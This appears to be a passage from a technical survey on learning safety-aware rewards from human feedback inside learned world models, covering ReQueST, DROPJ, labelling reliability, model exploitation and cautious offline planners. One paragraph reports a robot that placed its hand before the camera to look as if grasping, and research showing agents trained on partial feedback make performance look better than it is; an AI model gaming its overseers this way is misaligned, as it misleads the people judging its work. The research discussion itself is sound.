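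The learned models did help explain failures. Rahtz and colleagues could load the frame where an agent went wrong, explore from there by keyboard, and watch the predicted reward change. They could also inspect the plans the agent had rejected. In one case, an agent walked away from a visible apple. One of its 128 plans led to the apple, but the reward model did not respond to it.

### Can people recognise the danger?

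The instructions told the contractors that the edge and the blocks were dangerous and showed pictures of them. The experiment therefore tests whether people can apply a known rule to blurry clips, which is easier than noticing a danger that nobody has mentioned.

People label harms very consistently when they know what to look for. For *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), three graduate students watched videos of simulated household robots, read a description of a possible harm, and said whether it had occurred. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

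Open-ended judgements are harder. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to compare a path planned by software with an expert driver's path in 151 difficult traffic scenes, and to say whether the software's path added any new threat. Three researchers from the project reached a kappa of 0.71. Annotators from outside the project were less consistent, because they found it hard to picture the car's motion from a path drawn on an image. An existing dataset scores planned paths using numerical human ratings of a few sample paths, but 40% of the software's highest-scoring paths still added a threat. This gives some support to asking about danger separately, as Rahtz and colleagues did with their all-or-nothing rule, instead of letting it lower an overall score.

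Experience also affects how well people spot hazards. In *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, Sun and Hua (2019) had 40 novice and 35 experienced drivers click as soon as they noticed a hazard in a video. The novices responded to fewer hazards and took longer. Both groups missed more of the hazards that were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a bus. Slow reactions matter less for labellers, who can replay a clip. But when the drivers watched the clips again and rated the risks, the novices still gave lower ratings. The drivers' confidence had no clear relation to how high they rated the risks, so a company that hires labellers cannot rely on confidence to identify the good ones.

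Labellers may also lack the view they need. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The developers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, training on feedback from people who see only part of the situation produces agents that make their performance look better than it is, go to excessive lengths to make a good impression, or both. In a learned simulator, labellers can see only what the cameras recorded. If an edge lies outside the picture, neither the labeller nor the reward model can take it into account, and another camera cannot be added once the recordings are finished.

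Rahtz and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for tasks of current practical interest. The evidence supports them for an edge, a block or a canal, but it is weaker for dangers that depend on speed, hidden objects or other people's next moves. Cabi and colleagues had already noted that sketches suit tasks where people can reliably compare two moments, and that tasks where speed matters would be hard to sketch.

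### Imitation, offline learning and learned constraints

Engineers could also train an agent to imitate the 46 hours of recorded play. Rahtz and colleagues argue that an imitator can be only as good as its demonstrations, while a planner can combine what it has learned to outperform them. ReQueST also does not need demonstrations of the task. However, it needs more data than imitation does, because it must also learn what happens in parts of the arena that good behaviour avoids. These arguments are reasonable, but the study did not include an imitation baseline, and the ReQueST agent, which misses one apple in three, does not yet show that planning works better.

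Rahtz and colleagues argue against offline reinforcement learning because people could label only behaviour that appears in the recordings, which would probably take more labels. Pace and colleagues later found support for this in experiments with simulated users, where learning from imagined queries took fewer answers than learning from recorded ones in all five tasks. Rahtz and colleagues also object that an offline agent could be tested only by running it in the real environment. ReQueST would avoid this problem if its simulator were accurate enough for safety tests, but theirs was not, so for now the objection applies to both methods.

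They most wanted a comparison with constrained reinforcement learning that used a constraint learned from people instead of one written in code. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) developed such a method in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. An evaluator marks a segment of behaviour unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, and the algorithm gives that label to every state in the segment. It then classes a state as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. If the canal robot falls in at the end of 70% of the segments that include the state one step from the water, that state is also classed as unsafe, although the robot is still dry there. The method produces a cautious strip much like the one that Rahtz and colleagues' contractors drew by hand. With enough feedback, it errs only by classing safe states as unsafe. However, the segments come from running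 the current policy, so the robot has to fall in before anyone can label the approach unsafe.

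## Experiments in which a person acts inside the learned simulator

A person who wants to label a fall into the canal can cause one on purpose inside a learned simulator, where it does no damage. Kazantzidis and colleagues built a method on this idea and published the full account in July 2026. They call it DROPJ, short for "Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and Justifications". They had presented a shorter version, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, at a conference earlier that year. The method has four steps:

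1. Engineers record trajectories in the real environment and train a world model on them, using Ha and Schmidhuber's design.
2. A person steers the agent inside the world model with a keyboard. After each key press, the model predicts the next latent code and the decoder draws the picture. The person explores widely and enters unsafe states on purpose.
3. A computer cuts random pairs of short clips from these drives. The person says which clip in each pair is better and whether safety was the reason, and a reward model learns from the answers.
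4. The agent starts work in the real environment, planning with both models by MPC.

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested DROPJ in Car Racing, using the game as the "real" environment. They recorded 600 episodes of 1,000 steps, drove ten more inside the world model, and compared pairs of 20-step clips. The deployed agent planned 15 steps ahead, chose among 15 simple plans such as "turn left, then go straight", and replanned every four steps.

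People had to give the labels because the game's scoring rules apply to the game's own states, not to imagined frames. Kazantzidis notes in *Data for 'Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications'* (2025) that the paper's own authors provided the data. They knew the task and the method far better than a hired contractor would.

Roboticists have since used the same idea on a larger scale. In *RynnWorld-Teleop* (2026), an operator's hand movements control a robot inside a learned simulator, and policies trained only on the resulting videos worked on real robots. In *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026), adding such data to real demonstrations raised success rates on all four real-world tasks. The operator has to perform well because those robots imitate what the operator does, but DROPJ uses the drives only for labelling, so the person can crash as often as is useful.

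### How a reason changes the label

The same group's earlier work was the source of attaching reasons to preferences. In *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022), a person compared two actions that an agent was considering in a small grid world and added a warning if at least one would be fatal. In simulation, warnings reduced the average number of deaths during training from 0.07 to 0.04. Asking about further possible actions after each warning reduced it to 0.02. Eight volunteers also trained a small mobile robot this way, in about five minutes each.

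DROPJ applies the idea to clips. It first asks whether each clip is safe, and asks for a preference only if both are. The answers determine a label $\mu$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that clip 1 is certainly better:

| Clip 1 safe? | Clip 2 safe? | Preference | $\mu$ | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not asked | $w_s$ | 1 |
| No | Yes | Not asked | $1 - w_s$ | 0 |
| No | No | Not asked | 0.5 | 0.5 |
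| Yes | Yes | Clip 1 | $w_{\text{def}}$ | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | Clip 2 | $1 - w_{\text{def}}$ | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The weight $w_s$ applies when safety decides the comparison, and $w_{\text{def}}$ applies to every other reason, such as covering more distance.

The preference model is the one that Christiano and colleagues used. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the clips' total predicted rewards, it gives $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)})$ as the probability that the person prefers clip 1. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

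$$-\mu \log p - (1-\mu)\log(1-p).$$

This is smallest when $p = \mu$. Suppose both clips keep the car on the road and the person prefers the first because the car travels farther in it. Then $\mu$ is 0.75, and the best fit is a difference in total reward of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. If the second clip instead ends on the grass, $\mu$ is 1, and no finite difference fits perfectly, so training keeps pushing the two totals apart for as long as it runs. A planner that adds up these rewards will then tend to give up some distance to stay off the grass.

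Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives, but the proof establishes a narrower claim. Each answer pushes on the difference $R_1 - R_2$ with strength $|p - \mu|$, where $p$ is the model's prediction and $\mu$ is the label. When the model is undecided, with $p = 0.5$, a safety label of 1 pushes with a strength of 0.5 and an ordinary label of 0.75 with a strength of 0.25. At $p = 0.9$, the safety label pushes less strongly than the ordinary one, at 0.1 compared with 0.15. The July version therefore limits the argument to uncertain predictions, a condition that the conference version left out.

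Even for uncertain predictions, the argument does not cover every safety label. If both clips are unsafe, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the label does not change an undecided model's prediction, so one wheel on the kerb and a long drive across the grass count as equally bad. The proof also does not involve the dynamics model, the planner or unlabelled states, so it does not limit how often the deployed car leaves the road.

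### A human driver against ReQueST's search

To compare ReQueST with the new approach, Kazantzidis and colleagues reimplemented ReQueST and labelled its queries themselves, instead of using a program as Reddy and colleagues had. They also built a variant called DROS, which uses the same three labels but takes its clips from a person's driving. Any difference in results between ReQueST and DROS should therefore come from how they produce the clips.

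DROS took much less time than ReQueST. ReQueST's best model needed 75 clips of 50 steps, and each clip took over three minutes to compute, so the person waited about four hours in total. Labelling took another 102 minutes. With DROS, the ten driven episodes took five minutes in total, and labelling took 61 minutes.

Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute DROS's results to more varied clips, and measured variety with a score that slides a window along each clip. Within the window, the score is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between states. For two states whose vectors have length 1 and meet at an angle $\theta$, this is

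$$1 - \cos^2\theta,$$

which is 0 if the vectors are identical and 1 if they are at right angles. The average was 25.64 for DROS and 14.38 for ReQueST. But the score measures how much changes *within* a clip, so a hundred copies of one eventful drive would also score well. The evidence for variety *between* clips is a two-dimensional map of all the states, on which those from DROS spread widely and those from ReQueST formed tighter clusters.

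A few regions of the map contained only ReQueST's states. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that these are rare situations that the agent doesn't need to prioritise. Giving them low priority is reasonable for a racing score but risky for safety, because a rare situation may be the dangerous one.

The gain in driving was modest. DROS had a higher mean return than ReQueST at every number of labels, but a one-sided test comparing the best model of each gave $p = 0.06$. The two methods did not differ in off-road driving ($p = 1$). The conference version had reported a significant difference in return between ReQueST and every other method. Each result comes from ten episodes driven by one trained model, so the tests do not measure how much the results would vary if someone repeated the driving, labelling and training.

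Doing all the driving in one session also means that no reward model exists yet, so the person can't target its mistakes as ReQueST's highest-reward queries do. This may have done little harm here because a planner with 15 simple plans has few opportunities to exploit errors. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest combining the methods, starting with one driving session and following it with a few rounds of ReQueST's search.

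Switching from labels to preferences made a bigger difference than changing the source of the clips. Although a comparison took about seven seconds and a label under two, every variant that used preferences had a considerably higher return than DROS after 20 minutes of feedback. Preferences alone did not clearly reduce off-road driving.

### What the safety reasons achieved

To isolate the effect of reasons, Kazantzidis and colleagues compared DROPJ with DROPe, a variant that asks for preferences, including "equal", but not for reasons. DROPe is equivalent to DROPJ with both weights set to 1. DROPe had a mean return of 2,423 and spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass or kerb. DROPJ had a mean return of 2,097, and the fraction of its steps on the grass or kerb was zero to three decimal places. Both differences were statistically significant. Giving a reason added only about half a second per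 question.

DROPJ's car slowed down for bends, and each episode covered about 39 fewer new stretches of road than DROPe's. Kazantzidis and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile in a city centre but not in a race. Ten episodes are too few to establish that the car is safe. Even if it stayed on the road in all ten, it could leave the road in up to 26% of future episodes, at 95% confidence.

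They also trained reward models with other weights, and the results show how little the theorem settles:

| $w_s$ | $w_{\text{def}}$ | Mean return | Steps off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1,095 | 21.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 1,332 | 11.7% |

In the last row, safety has the larger weight, as the theorem requires, yet the car left the road almost twice as often as with no reasons. Within each pair of rows, giving safety more weight than other reasons helped, but lowering the safety weight from 1 to 0.9 did more harm than the reasons could offset. A label of 0.9 corresponds to a difference in total reward of only about 2.2, whereas a label of 1 puts no upper limit on that difference.

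A harder version of the game adds other cars and potholes, which slow the car. The person names the most serious danger in the pair, and the label uses that danger's weight. With potholes but no other cars, weighting both dangers above other reasons reduced off-road driving and pothole hits. It also raised the return, because the car got stuck less often. With other cars, the same approach reduced collisions but increased pothole hits and driving on grass, so neither setting was clearly safer.

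Small changes in the weights had large effects. Lowering the weights for potholes and cars from 1 to 0.98 almost eliminated off-road driving, but the car then hit more potholes and other cars. When Kazantzidis and colleagues lowered only the weight for collisions, pothole hits also rose, because collisions often knocked the car into a pothole.

In this version, someone must list and rank the dangers in advance. The interface offers the choices grass, pothole, car and "default", so an unanticipated danger would have to go under "default", which may have a lower weight. The simpler version, in which the person only says whether each clip is safe, suits unknown dangers better because the person can mark a clip unsafe even if nobody anticipated the danger in it.

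Other researchers use reasons without changing the strength of the preference. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) trains a network with two outputs, one for the reward and one that predicts the person's reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The outputs share internal features, so the reasons influence which features the network learns. With 350 comparisons, adding the learned reward to a hand-written one raised a simulated off-road vehicle's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. This result measures the effect of the whole learned reward, so it doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

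Another option is to treat safety as a constraint instead of including it in the reward. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) do this in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, collecting preferences and yes-or-no safety labels separately. This prevents performance gains accumulated over many steps from compensating for a safety violation, which can happen in DROPJ.

### What the recordings had to contain

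Kazantzidis and colleagues describe DROPJ's training as completely safe, with no unsafe states. This is true of everything that happens inside the world model, but it leaves out the recordings. While recording, they mostly explored safely but sometimes drove unsafely on purpose, following their own advice to include unsafe behaviour.

Those steps would count as accidents on a real road. For comparison, a model-free agent that learned from the true reward spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training. The 600 recordings contain 600,000 steps, so if 5% of the steps were off the road, 30,000 would be unsafe. Like Rahtz and colleagues, they used trial runs in the "real" environment to pick the best model for each method.

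DROPJ therefore does not show that safe demonstrations are enough, and Kazantzidis and colleagues did not repeat their experiment without the off-road driving. The best evidence that safe demonstrations are enough is still Rahtz and colleagues' test with all accidents removed from the recordings, but that test depended on near-unsafe states.

A person driving inside the world model is limited by what the model can produce. However, someone who steered the canal robot off the path and saw it roll across the water would notice that something was wrong, so driving inside the model is a useful way to check for gaps in the training recordings. A search that maximises a score cannot detect that an image is absurd. To fill a gap, the engineers would still have to find or stage a recording of what really happens.

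Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested how many recordings the method needs. They had stopped at 600 because the world model's error on held-out data was no longer falling. For the test, they trained new world models on only 25 and 10 recordings and repeated the driving and labelling with each.

With 25 recordings, the world model could barely recreate bends. Performance and safety declined less than one might expect, only slightly for DROPJ and more for the variant without reasons. With ten recordings, both methods collapsed because the world model was no longer good enough for planning.

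The result for 25 recordings is encouraging, but danger is easy to capture in Car Racing. Grass borders the whole track, so almost any recording shows both the danger and the approach to it. If a rarer hazard appeared in six of the 600 recordings, a random selection of 25 would miss it about 77% of the time. In the version with potholes and other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that the method generally needed more recordings.

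They also changed the game after training, and describe the effects without giving figures:

- **Road width.** A wider road made little difference. On a narrower one, the variant without reasons could not stay on the road unless they retuned the planner. DROPJ's car kept trying to stay on, even where it barely fitted.
- **Direction and car size.** The car could still drive the track in the opposite direction. A larger car did slightly worse.
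- **Colour.** Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both caused a large drop in performance.

Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green, so it still worked as long as one of the two colours remained. The encoder may also have failed, since it had not been trained on the new colours either. DROPJ's reasons could not prevent this, because they strengthen a label without indicating which part of the picture made the clip unsafe.

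Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use reasons to address this kind of mistake. In their example, a person always prefers a large red box to a small blue one, and the reward model learns to prefer red. Their method has the person write a reason, such as "it picks up the large box", and a language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers $\psi$. If $\phi$ is the network's description of the clip, the part of it that relates to the reason is

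$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi.$$

Training makes this part account for the preference and discourages the rest from doing so. When the researchers swapped the colours, the reward model ranked pairs of clips correctly up to 1.5 times as often as models trained by other methods.

This can help the reward model ignore colour, but it can't teach the world model to predict what happens on a red road. For that, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding a few real recordings from the new conditions, or artificially varying the colours, textures and lighting in the existing recordings. Both methods make the recordings cover more conditions, but engineers need to know roughly what will change.

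### How reliable the safety labels were

A second person labelled the same 600 pairs of clips for DROPJ, following the same instructions but free to decide debatable cases. Both people skipped 172 pairs and one of them skipped another 38, so more than a third of the pairs lacked an answer from at least one person. Some of the skipped pairs showed hallucinations, in which the world model had generated something impossible or unrecognisable. The version with potholes and other cars had more hallucinations, so it needed more comparisons.

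Other pairs were hard to answer. The instructions were to skip a pair if one clip showed the car returning to the road and the other showed it staying on the grass, because both are unsafe. As a result, the reward model received no direct comparison showing that returning to the road is better than staying off it. This information matters only when the car has skidded onto the grass.

The two people agreed closely on safety. When at least one clip in a pair was unsafe, they gave conflicting answers on 6 of the 293 pairs that both answered (2%). The rate rises to 12% if pairs that only one of them skipped count as disagreements. When both clips were safe, they disagreed on 23% of the pairs that both answered, mostly over matters of taste such as how wide to take a bend.

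The car trained using the second person's labels had a similar return and spent no steps off the road. It drove near the edge slightly more often, probably because this person had accepted more of the borderline clips as safe. This is the only time the labelling was repeated with a different person.

Kazantzidis and colleagues then deliberately introduced errors into the answers. Changing 60% of the answers for pairs of safe clips harmed DROPJ little, because each mistake only moved a label from 0.75 to 0.25. The variants without reasons did much worse, since their labels moved from 1 to 0. Errors about safety were far more harmful. DROPJ partly withstood them up to 10%, but once more than 15% of the safety-critical answers were wrong (about 49 of the 325 above), its performance collapsed, as did that of the other variants.

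This leaves an ample margin for people who disagree 2% of the time, but a smaller one for ordinary labellers. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that reward learning with this preference model gets worse when more than 10% of the labels are wrong, and that human labellers realistically disagree about 25% of the time. Grass is also easy to recognise, and Kazantzidis and colleagues knew exactly what to look for.

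Their errors were also random, whereas people tend to repeat the same mistake. Suppose 3% of the canal robot's safety-critical clips show thin ice, and the labeller mistakes it for wet stone every time. The overall error rate is far below 15%, but every label about ice is wrong, and the robot learns that ice is safe.

Kazantzidis and colleagues propose checking answers automatically with an ensemble of reward models, trained on verified answers, that flags any new answer that differs from its prediction. In a preliminary test, it easily caught obvious slips. It would be less likely to catch the mistake about ice, because the labeller who verifies the first answers would make the same mistake and the ensemble would learn it.

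## What happens when planning leaves the recorded data

Correct labels protect an agent only if its dynamics model predicts the right states. The model's errors are largest where there is little recorded data, and a planner that searches for high reward tends to choose plans that lead there, because some of the errors make bad plans look good. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the term became popular after Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 work on world models.

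### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

Suppose the canal robot has to take a parcel to a house 30 metres away across the water. The safe route over the footbridge is 120 metres long. Delivery is worth 20, every 10 metres of driving costs 1, and falling into the canal costs 100. Planning then goes wrong as follows:

1. The planner proposes many routes, including the footbridge and a straight line across the water.
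2. The dynamics model predicts where each route leads. Its recordings contain many trips over paving and none off the edge, so it extrapolates and predicts that the robot rolls across the water.
3. The reward model scores the predicted states. The footbridge gets 20 − 12 = 8 and the straight line gets 20 − 3 = 17.
4. The planner chooses the straight line. The robot falls in, and the real total is about −100.

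The reward model would have correctly scored a picture of the robot in the water at −100, but the dynamics model never produced one. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a real accident in which a robotaxi's software failed to model a pedestrian trapped under the car, and the car drove on, dragging the person. A penalty for dragging people has no effect if the predicted scene has nobody under the car.

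Searching for the highest-scoring plan also amplifies unbiased errors. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good. The model's scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 990 plans that stay in well-recorded places and 2 for the ten that cross poorly recorded places. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the highest-scoring plan is one of those ten more than 99% of the time, and its score is about 3 too high on average. With 100 such plans instead of ten, the highest score is about 5 too high on average.

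*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formal definition. A learned model $\hat{\mathcal{T}}$ of the true dynamics $\mathcal{T}$ is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat{\mathcal{T}}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{\mathcal{T}}}(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the expected discounted reward. In other words, the model ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that when the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all of them exactly as reality does or rates them all equally. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies does not help.

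Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a large one becomes possible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest one-step error in any state, measured as total variation distance. The model and reality cannot both disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}.$$

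The left side is the effective planning horizon, which can be up to about 32 steps for $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. Rewards in ReQueST's navigation task run from −10 to 1, so the same horizon allows a reversal of up to 11, more than the penalty for one unsafe step. The formula also requires a small error in *every* state. At the canal's edge the model is completely wrong, so $\delta$ is 1, and an exact version of the formula then allows a horizon of only $1 + \varepsilon$ steps.

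### How the mix of recordings changes the predictions

In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) varied how often the recorded behaviour departed from a default action, such as the usual kick at a ball. They then used world models trained on the recordings to plan in four tasks, including pushing blocks with a robot arm. They measured regret on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random action averages 1. Average regret was 0.13 when 25% of the clips showed a non-default action, 0.26 when 5% did, and 0.69 when 0.5% did.

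The quality of the predicted videos did not show which decisions were bad. In a simulated block-pushing task, the 22% of decisions whose predicted videos were closest to the real ones, pixel by pixel, had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

Giving the unusual clips more weight in training helped when there were enough of them. In the same task, it reduced regret from 0.25 to 0.17 when 5% of the clips were unusual, but made no difference when only 0.5% were.

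Recordings of safe behaviour have a related weakness, which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, describe with a short proof. Suppose the driver always takes the same action $\pi(x)$ in situation $x$. For every predictor $f(x,a)$ of the outcome, there is another that ignores the action,

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)),$$

and fits the recordings equally well. If every recording at the canal's edge shows the driver braking, the data are consistent with a model in which braking stops the robot, but also with one in which the robot always stops at the edge. The second model predicts a safe stop even when the robot accelerates. The proof does not show that trained networks behave like this, only that the recordings do not rule it out.

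In tests, some existing robot simulators predicted success for actions that should fail. For *MiraBench* (2026), researchers introduced a change that should make the task fail, and people judged the clips that the simulators then generated. DreamDojo-2B still showed success in 60% of its clips, Happy Horse in 38%, and Wan2.1-14B in none. Each figure comes from about 30 clips. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also reports that existing models are consistently worse at predicting failed runs than successful ones.

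Xu and colleagues tested whether recordings of failures correct this. They altered successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper release too early, and carried out the altered actions to see which ones failed. On a physical robot arm that moved a cup, they gave a model further training on 31 successful demonstrations. For 27 of 30 failing action sequences, comparison with recorded images showed that the model's predicted images were closer to success than to failure. Adding 90 failures and 24 altered runs that still succeeded to the training data reduced this to 10 of 30. Human raters saw half of the cases, and in those, none of the corrected model's predictions for failing actions appeared to show success.

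The type of failure also mattered. In simulation, Xu and colleagues compared 140 failures from altered demonstrations with 140 from a robot's own attempts. Training on the altered demonstrations widened the gap between the predicted values of successful and failing actions to 0.124, compared with 0.014 for the robot's own failures. This is possibly because an altered demonstration matches the original up to the moment of the change, so the training data include two actions with different results in nearly the same situation. For the canal robot, this would mean recording several different actions from the same approach to the edge, not just more approaches.

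A model that predicts fewer successes is not necessarily more accurate. In one set of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues' corrected model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of failing actions, but it predicted failure for 99% of successful ones, so a planner using it would reject almost every action. In a kitchen simulator, training on failed grasps initially reduced the robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17.

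Training on failed attempts affects imitators and world models differently. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026), adding 8,000 failed attempts at a pushing task reduced an imitator's success rate from 15.1% to 13.6%, because it copied the mistakes. The average success rate of policies trained inside a world model rose from 17.3% to 18.5%, but this gain is smaller than the variation between runs. The extra data also made the world model less likely to predict success for noisy actions that would fail.

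Conventional simulators can produce some of these failures without causing damage. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) reports that when a robot's contact with an object fails, existing world models predict the result barely better than a model that assumes nothing moves. Training on 62,000 simulated trajectories that included failures reduced the error in predicted object positions by 28% and also improved predictions for real failures. This works for dropped objects because engineers know how to simulate them, but it does not help with a danger nobody has thought to simulate.

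### Treating the unfamiliar as bad

One response to model exploitation is to make the planner avoid states and actions that the recordings do not cover. Two methods from 2020 established this approach. In *MOReL* (2020), Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues train four dynamics models on the same recordings. Where any two of them disagree by more than a threshold, the planner treats the state and action as unknown:

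$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \text{HALT} & \text{if } \max_{i,j} \|f_i(s_t,a_t) - f_j(s_t,a_t)\| > \text{threshold} \\ \text{the usual prediction} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $f_i$ is the prediction of model $i$. HALT is an invented state that no action can leave, with a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. In the canal example, the straight line leads to HALT as soon as it leaves the path, and the footbridge wins.

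*MOPO* (2020), by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, replaces this hard stop with a penalty:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues use the largest spread that any model in the ensemble predicts as $u$. The agent can then cross a small unfamiliar patch if the reward on the other side is large enough. This is useful when the patch is harmless, but it also means that a large reward can outweigh a real danger. The straight line across the canal has an advantage of 9 over the footbridge, so MOPO rejects it only if the penalties along the way add up to more than 9.

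In theory, $\lambda$ should be very large. If rewards are at most 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a value of 99 guarantees that the penalised total never exceeds the real one, as long as $u$ is at least the model's true error. A one-step error of 1% is then penalised by about a full step's reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues leave $\lambda$ for the user to choose and acknowledge that their error estimate has no guarantee.

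Both methods depend on detecting what is unfamiliar. If all four of MOReL's models were trained on data from paving and all predict that the robot rolls across the water, their predictions agree and the planner gets no warning.

### Why caution reduces the coverage needed

Planning with a single fitted model requires recordings that cover the resulting plan, which does not exist when engineers make the recordings. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, prove that a cautious planner avoids this requirement. Their algorithm keeps a set $\mathcal{M}_D$ of all candidate models that fit the recordings nearly as well as the best one, and judges each policy by the worst of them:

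$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{M}_D} V^{\pi}_P.$$

Here $V^\pi_P$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under model $P$. Write $\hat{V}^\pi$ for its worst-case value and $V^\pi$ for its real one. If the true dynamics are in the set, $\hat{V}^\pi$ is never higher than $V^\pi$. For any policy $\pi^*$ chosen for comparison,

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat{\pi}} \;\le\; V^{\pi^*} - \hat{V}^{\hat{\pi}} \;\le\; V^{\pi^*} - \hat{V}^{\pi^*}.$$

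The second step holds because $\hat{\pi}$ has the highest worst-case value. The right-hand side no longer contains $\hat{\pi}$, so the recordings only have to cover $\pi^*$. With $n$ recorded transitions, Uehara and Sun show that with probability $1-\delta$ the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger_{\pi^*} \ln(c'|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of candidate models, $c$ and $c'$ are constants, and $C^\dagger_{\pi^*}$ compares the candidates' errors under $\pi^*$ with their errors on the recordings.

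This is the best theoretical argument for learning from safe demonstrations. Let the reward be 1 for each safe step and 0 for each unsafe one, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy of a careful driver who never has an accident. Given enough recordings of that driver, the planned policy is almost as safe as $\pi^*$, even though no recording shows an accident.

The argument requires that the reward correctly identify unsafe states nobody has recorded and that the candidate models include the true dynamics. Both conditions are hard to meet with camera images. A collection of networks trained on video of a dry robot may contain none that predicts a fall into the water, so even the worst case among them would understate the danger.

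### What caution costs

A cautious planner also rejects safe options that nobody recorded. If the recordings contain no footbridge crossings, MOReL treats the bridge like the water. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and perfect planning, the resulting loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty per step and $T$ is the time at which the best policy first enters unknown territory. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, all values lie between −100 and 100. If the best policy reaches the bridge after 100 steps, the loss can be as high as 73. If it gets there after 500 steps, the limit is about 1.3. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from the recordings can do much better in the worst case.

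Starting states need coverage even with a cautious planner. In MOReL's guarantee, a policy's predicted value can exceed its real value by up to

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D_0 + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha,$$

where $D_0$ is the total variation distance between the recorded and real distributions of starting states, and $\alpha$ is the largest one-step error in known territory. If 5% of real trips begin in places where no recording does, the first term is 10. An $\alpha$ of 0.001 adds another 20.

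In Kidambi and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking robots, planning without the safeguard often worked well at first, then deteriorated after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, apparently because the policy had begun to exploit errors in the model. With the safeguard, learning was much more stable, and the predicted value never substantially exceeded the real one.

Both groups used recordings of varying quality from the same three simulated robots, and the recordings included rewards. The table shows their average scores, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

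| Recorded behaviour | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 39 |
| Moderately skilled | 29 | 72 |
| Everything from a training run, from poor to moderately skilled | 53 | 61 |
| Moderately skilled and expert | 44 | 86 |

Both methods did worst with random behaviour alone. MOPO did best with the training run, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in the moderately skilled recordings varied too little. MOReL, however, did better with the moderately skilled recordings than with the training run. The scores measure how well the robots moved and do not count accidents, so they cannot show which source is safest.

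A cautious agent can also go beyond the behavior it has seen. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah running and changed the reward so that it had to jump. Under the new reward, the best recorded run would have scored 1,809, planning without MOPO's uncertainty penalty scored 2,971, and MOPO scored 4,017.

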